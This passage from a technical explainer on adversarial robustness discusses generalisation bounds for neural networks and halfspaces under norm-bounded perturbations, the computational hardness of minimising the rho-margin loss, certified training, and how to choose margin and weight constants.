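The product d(n + 1) is close to the number of weights in the network. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, the factor in the second bracket is about 534. If ΛW = ρ = 1 and γ = 0.1, reducing 2C to 0.1 takes about 138 million examples. A linear model with W = 1 and no bias needs 441 examples for p = 2.

Their second bound replaces this factor with the number of different activation patterns the data can produce. A pattern specifies whether each hidden unit is active, inactive or exactly at its threshold at the worst perturbation of an example. Under some assumptions, part of this count is at most n raised to a power of order 1/γ². At γ = 0.1 that power is of order 100, so the bound isn't practical, but it is a step towards a result that doesn't depend on d.

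Some dependence on d may be unavoidable for other network classes. Yin and colleagues consider networks constrained only by the spectral norms of their weight matrices, which measure how much each matrix can stretch a vector. Under ∞-norm perturbations, the complexity of this class is at least proportional to γ√(d/N). This lower bound doesn't apply to the network class here, which for p = ∞ limits the sum of the absolute weights of each hidden unit.

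The more recent *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the increase in complexity due to the perturbation without depending on width, depth or dimension. A perturbation of size γ can raise a model's loss by at most γ times the loss's steepest slope, so the complexity rises by no more than that. For linear models, the argument recovers the earlier bounds, including the 1/√N factor. For the network class and the ρ-margin loss, the increase is at most γΛW/ρ, a bound that doesn't shrink as N grows.

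This is a serious limitation for robust training. In the two-point example with inputs ±0.2 and γ = 0.1, networks needed ΛW > 5ρ before minimising the ρ-margin loss gave a robust model. The allowed increase in C then exceeds 0.5, and since the bound contains 2C, it is vacuous. Chu avoids the problem in a comparison with older bounds by letting γ shrink with the sample size, as N^(−1/d). This works for measuring how far a sample is from its population, but an attacker's perturbation size doesn't depend on how much data the learner collected.

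Experiments disagree on whether the gap between robust training and test performance grows with the number of pixels. Yin and colleagues report that it does on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and that penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values improves robust generalisation. Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images and found a larger gap at 196 pixels than at 3,136, and no sharp growth with width or depth. Neither result settles whether the bounds are loose, because the experiments measure particular trained models, whereas Rademacher complexity is a property of the whole class of models.

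### How hard is it to minimise the ρ-margin loss?

The optimisation error may be the largest obstacle. Results on the complexity of learning halfspaces show that the zero gradients that hinder gradient descent are only part of the difficulty.

Take a linear model without a bias and with ‖w‖_q = W. Its ρ-margin loss is 1 if y w·x/W is at most γ, and 0 if it is at least γ + ρ/W. Hence

robust error at radius γ ≤ ρ-margin risk ≤ robust error at radius γ + ρ/W.

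A method that minimises the ρ-margin risk to within ε therefore finds a halfspace whose robust error at radius γ is at most ε above the lowest robust error at the slightly larger radius. Diakonikolas and colleagues studied how long it takes to reach goals of this kind. In the table, OPT is the lowest robust error of any halfspace at radius γ, and the learner's halfspace must withstand perturbations of size (1 − ν)γ.

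| Slack ν | Norm | Robust error to reach | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p = ∞ | constant × OPT + ε | Not polynomial in d/ε |
| Any ν > 0 | 2 ≤ p < ∞ | (1 + τ) OPT + ε | (1/τ)^O(p/(ν²γ²)) × polynomial in d/ε |
| Any ν > 0 | p = ∞ | (1 + τ) OPT + ε | d^O(log(1/τ)/(ν²γ²)) × polynomial in 1/ε |
| Some small constant | p = ∞ | 1.5 OPT + ε | At least about d^(1/γ²) |

The first row assumes that efficient randomised algorithms can't solve all NP problems. The last row assumes that even approximate versions of the satisfiability problem take exponential time.

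The last row also applies to the ρ-margin loss. When ρ/W is a suitably small fraction of γ, a fast method for minimising the ρ-margin risk would reach that row's goal with a factor of 1 instead of 1.5. So under the same assumption, no such method exists for ∞-norm perturbations. Ignoring constants, d^(1/γ²) is about 10^289 for γ = 0.1 and d = 784. The problem is easier for 2-norm perturbations, but *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), by the same three authors, shows that the running time must still grow almost exponentially in 1/γ².

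The algorithm behind the positive results uses an online learner, which updates a halfspace after each mistake and makes at most M mistakes if some halfspace fits all the examples with enough margin. The algorithm repeatedly picks a random example that the current halfspace gets wrong and passes it to the online learner. Some of these examples are noise that even the best halfspace gets wrong. But as long as the current error is above (1 + τ) OPT, each pick has a chance of at least τ/2 of being useful, meaning that the best halfspace gets it right. After at most M + 1 useful picks in a row, the error must be at most (1 + τ) OPT. Such a run is rare, so the algorithm restarts many times and keeps the best result, which makes the running time exponential in M. For finite p, M is of order p/(ν²γ²).

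This algorithm can give a model with a low ρ-margin risk even though it doesn't minimise the ρ-margin loss. If it finds a halfspace that withstands perturbations of size γ + ρ/W, the halfspace's ρ-margin risk is at most its robust error at that radius.

All these results are for proper learners, which must output a halfspace. Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open whether other learners could be much faster. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) concerns bagging, which trains models on random subsamples and combines their votes. A vote among linear classifiers is generally not a linear classifier, so the H-consistency bounds for the linear class don't cover it.

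The hardness results rely on specially built distributions, and ordinary data may be much easier. In practice, one can train with a loss that has a useful slope at negative margins, such as the hinge loss, and then compute the ρ-margin risk on the training set. The robust margin bound holds for every model in the class, however it was trained. With the constants from the linear example and a million training examples, a training ρ-margin risk of 0.04 guarantees a robust error of at most 0.067. The optimisation error is at most 0.04, because the lowest training risk can't be negative.

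### When the worst perturbation is unknown

This check works for linear models, but for a network even the training risk is difficult to compute. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri derive an explicit formula for the worst perturbation when p = 2 and the input is farther than γ from the origin, but using it requires specifying which hidden units are active, inactive or at their threshold. Ten units have 59,049 possible combinations of these states, and a hundred have about 5 × 10^47.

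In practice, adversarial training searches for a damaging perturbation by following gradients. The search may miss the worst one, so the measured loss can be too low. If it underestimates the trained model's average loss by *a*, the optimisation error increases by *a*. Calculating *a* requires finding the worst perturbations, so a low training loss under attack is not enough for a guarantee.

The alternative is to overestimate the loss. Yin and colleagues use a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem whose solution gives an upper limit on how much a perturbation can change a one-hidden-layer network's scores. The resulting loss is never below the true adversarial loss. Its sampling term depends only logarithmically on d if the sum of the absolute first-layer weights is bounded. The guarantee is valid, but a loose relaxation makes the training loss high even for a robust network. The H-consistency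 bounds also don't apply to this new loss, so a low value certifies a model but doesn't show how close it is to the best in its class.

### Choosing ρ, W, B and Λ

For linear models with p = 2 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is at most

(2(W + B + γW/2)/ρ + 5.92)/√N.

The bound depends on W, B and ρ only through the ratios W/ρ and B/ρ. Raising W/ρ shrinks the remainder but increases the sampling term. The next table uses the same uniform data, with B = ρ = 1 and γ = 0.1, and its totals assume perfect optimisation.

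| W | Upper limit on the remainder | Total, N = 10,000 | Total, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.34 | 0.084 |
| 20 | 0.028 | 0.53 | 0.078 |
| 50 | 0.011 | 1.14 | 0.12 |

The best W is about 5 for ten thousand examples and about 16 for a million. On these data, the best W grows like N^(1/4) and the best total shrinks like N^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many examples. If few inputs lie near the decision boundary, W can be smaller and the total can shrink faster as N grows.

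These figures apply when the designer fixes the constants before seeing the data. Comparing several settings on the same training set requires dividing δ by the number of settings. For 20 settings, this raises 5.92 to 7.68, a small increase.

The bias limit B is easier to choose, and B = ρ is a sensible default unless fitting the data requires a larger bias. Raising B above ρ increases the sampling term without improving the factor in the class-specific bound. Lowering B from ρ to 0.1ρ reduces the sampling term by only 0.0018 at a million examples, but raises the factor from 1 to 10.

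For networks, only ΛW/ρ and ΛB/ρ matter, because multiplying the output weights by a constant and dividing the input weights and bias by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. The trade-off is the same as for linear models, but the known bounds require many more examples. With 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and no bias, raising ΛW/ρ from 1 to 10 increases the number they require for 2C = 0.1 from 138 million to about 14 billion.
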